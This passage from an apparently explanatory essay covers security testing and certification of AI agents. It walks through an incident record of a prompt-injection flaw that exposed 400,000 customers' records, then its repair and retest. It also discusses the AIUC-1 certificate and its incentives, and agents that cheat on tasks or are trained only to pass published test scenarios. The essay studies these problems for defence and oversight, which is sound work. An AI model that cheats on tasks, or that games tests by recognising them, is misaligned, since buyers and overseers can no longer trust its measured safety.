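| Severity | Critical, because any customer could reach 400,000 people's records |
| Evidence of a flaw | Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure (OWASP list for language models, 2025) |
| Evidence of testing only | Measure 2.7 (NIST AI framework) |
| Root cause | The agent used a database account that could read every customer's records |
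| Immediate action | Uploads switched off on 3 March |
| Owner and deadline | Head of customer systems, 17 March |
| Repair | Since 12 March, the database has returned only the signed-in customer's records |
| Retest | 16 March, by a tester who didn't work on the repair; the 12 successful attacks and 600 new variants all failed |
| Release decision | The head of security allowed uploads again on 17 March |
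| Next test | After any new model, tool, data source or permission, and no later than 17 June |

One row of labels lists the OWASP entries, which count against the product, and the other lists the NIST entry, which shows only that the company tested the product.

The repair is also more convincing than the 600 failed attacks alone. By the rule of three, those failures imply that similar attacks succeed at most about 0.5% of the time, and a determined attacker could still get through at that rate. The database now blocks access to other customers' records even if the model requests them. A tester can check this directly by making the agent request one, without having to fool it first.

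A company couldn't complete such a record for each of the 573 findings in the Llama Scout test, but it could group findings with the same root cause and write one record per group. A single excessive permission may explain dozens of successful attacks, and removing it could prevent them all.

The company should also limit who can see the full record until the flaw is fixed. The Bank of England has firms remove personal information and technical details such as server names from the reports they send to regulators. The company could likewise give customers a version without the attack text, as long as it includes the severity, the repair and the retest result.

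### Who can stop a release

Someone needs the power to keep a dangerous feature switched off. In AIUC's refund-agent example, the report records the acceptance criteria, the repair and the retest, but the financial institution decides whether to use the agent. This makes sense because the institution is responsible for its customers and knows what the agent is for. But a manager with a sales target could then accept the risk on the customers' behalf.

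A company could make this harder by setting its limits before the test and giving the head of security a veto. The chief executive might be able to overrule the veto, but only by signing an explanation for the record. Few executives would want to sign one for a flaw that exposes 400,000 customers. If the veto goes unused for several years, an auditor should ask whether the products were unusually safe or the head of security was reluctant to use it.

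Banks have an outside supervisor who can press them to finish their fixes. Most companies with a chatbot have no such supervisor, but a large customer can apply similar pressure by refusing to renew a contract until the supplier shows that its fixes passed a retest.

### AIUC-1, a certificate that requires attacks

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents that includes many of these features. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance, launched it in 2025. Kvist, one of its founders, told Fortune (2025) that the idea is like car crash testing, where independent bodies run the tests instead of the carmaker.

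AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls and maps them to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. This is an advance on a certificate that only requires a company to have a testing procedure. But certification typically takes four to ten weeks, while the attack phase alone of a DORA test takes at least 12. A short test may be enough for a simple agent, but probably not for one that moves money at a large bank.

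AIUC does a great deal of the work itself:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from outside companies and experts |
| Help the client fix gaps before the test | AIUC |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Review the evidence and write the audit report | An outside auditor whom the client chooses |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange the insurance | AIUC, with an insurance company that pays the claims |

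According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's team helps the client fix gaps and develop missing policies, then runs the attacks, and the audit follows. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. Sensiba, another auditor, says its final report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The outside auditor is therefore independent of the repairs, but seems to rely on AIUC to run the attacks, which provide the most important evidence.

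Helping clients before the test is useful because every flaw they fix makes the agent safer. But AIUC may be less inclined to look for weaknesses in defences it helped to build, and the client may learn what the test will contain. AIUC could address both problems by having another red team attack a random sample of the agents it has tested.

### Thousands of scenarios

Published figures for the size of the AIUC-1 test differ. The wiki page *AIUC-1* quotes an announcement by the software company UiPath, which mentions more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios" in connection with its certification. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs had its agents certified with more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) gives 5,000 as the size of the general test library. The figures may be for different products, or the library may have grown between tests.

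Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, points out that many of the 5,000 scenarios are variants of the same technique, such as the same injection in another language. A buyer needs to know how many involve the tools that the agent can use. If only 20 scenarios try to obtain an unauthorised refund, the other 4,980 wouldn't make the refund tool any safer. Even if the agent resists each of the 20 once, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

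Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which of its systems to certify and with which tools and data. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. AIUC itself recommended to the financial regulators that firms record which versions, tools and permissions an assessment covers. Buyers should ask for this information for any agent with an AIUC-1 certificate.

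A company can add its AIUC-1 certificate to a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. But as Zeltser explains, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly test results. Mindgard reports that AIUC hasn't published what it does when an agent fails a quarterly test. It could suspend the certificate, give the client time to fix the problem, or test again, and the certificate would mean something different in each case.

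### Does insurance keep the tester honest?

Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies whose clients paid for the inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. This partly answers the comparison, since the rating agencies didn't insure the bonds they rated.

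But the incentive is weaker than it sounds. According to Mindgard, a partner insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission that may depend partly on the number of losses. AIUC also earns money by certifying clients, some of whom may never buy insurance. A leak that nobody notices, or that harms people who never claim, costs neither company anything. The insurer has more to lose than AIUC, so it would be a good candidate to pay for independent checks of the tests.

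Insurance claims data could eventually show whether the certificate predicts safety. If only certified agents can get the insurance, there are no insured agents without AIUC-1 to compare them with. AIUC could instead check whether agents that did badly in their first test later had more claims than agents that did well. If they didn't, the test would be measuring something other than the risks that customers face.

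This would take time, because with 100 insured agents and a 2% chance of a claim per agent each year, AIUC would see about two claims a year, far too few to compare anything. It could learn faster by also counting near misses, such as an unauthorised refund that an employee stopped. AIUC's submission recommends that financial firms classify near misses in a common way, so its own clients could start using a common classification now.

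### Publishing results without giving away the test

Buyers could compare products more easily if testers published their results. Suppose a tester runs several AI agents through the same 25 scenarios and publishes how often each one cheats on its task. If one agent cheats in 1% of runs and another in 50%, the gap helps a buyer choose between them, even if another test would give different exact figures.

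Results for each scenario are more useful than an average. If an agent is tested in 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each, an average cheating rate of 1% could mean that it cheats in 1% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company that plans to use the agent for the kind of task in that one scenario would want to know which is true.

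The danger is that developers will train their models to do well in the published scenarios. A model that learns not to cheat in 25 realistic situations may also cheat less elsewhere, or it may only learn to recognise those situations. The tester can check which has happened by keeping some similar scenarios secret. If an agent's cheating rate falls from 8% to 1% in the public scenarios but stays at 8% in the secret ones, the developer has improved the score without improving the agent much.

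Testers can also publish a test's results without publishing the attack. British regulators describe the weaknesses found across the sector in CBEST tests but don't name the firms. Before 2023 they shared the findings only with firms that had taken part, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023). Other banks can now learn from the results, though customers still can't find out how their own bank did. For a chatbot, a tester could publish the product's name, its version, the kind of data that leaked and whether a retest succeeded, while keeping the prompts private.

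### Which features have the best evidence

The table ranks the main features by the strength of the evidence that they make systems safer, strongest first. Ranking them by cost or likely benefit would give a different order.

| Feature | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by outsiders | Randomised comparison with 9% fewer injuries | Workplaces, where hazards are easier to see |
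| Repairs that remove the root cause | Several studies link fewer ways into a system and prompt updates to fewer security incidents | Careful firms may differ in other ways |
| Retests with new variants | Experiments in which AI defences stopped old attacks but not adapted ones | They measured successful attacks, not real incidents |
| Retests after a change | Large differences between versions of the same AI model | No comparison with a fixed timetable |
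| Threat-led tests of live systems | 469 successful tactics in 13 tests of financial firms | No figures on later breaches |
| Public results for each scenario | Buyers can see differences that an average hides | Developers may train for the test |
| Insurance linked to a certificate | The tester may lose money if it is careless | Needs claims data |

Threat-led testing ranks below retesting mainly because nobody has measured its effect on breaches, but regulators could measure it. If DORA supervisors can't test every bank in the first year of a three-year cycle, they could choose at random which banks go first. For a year or two they would have two similar groups, one tested and one still waiting, whose breach rates they could compare.

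Counting breaches probably wouldn't be enough to show whether a test works. With 50 banks in each group, a test that halved the yearly risk of a serious breach from 10% to 5% would mean about five breaches a year in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Supervisors could instead send testers to both groups for a week without warning and count how many basic weaknesses, such as passwords in spreadsheets, they can still exploit.
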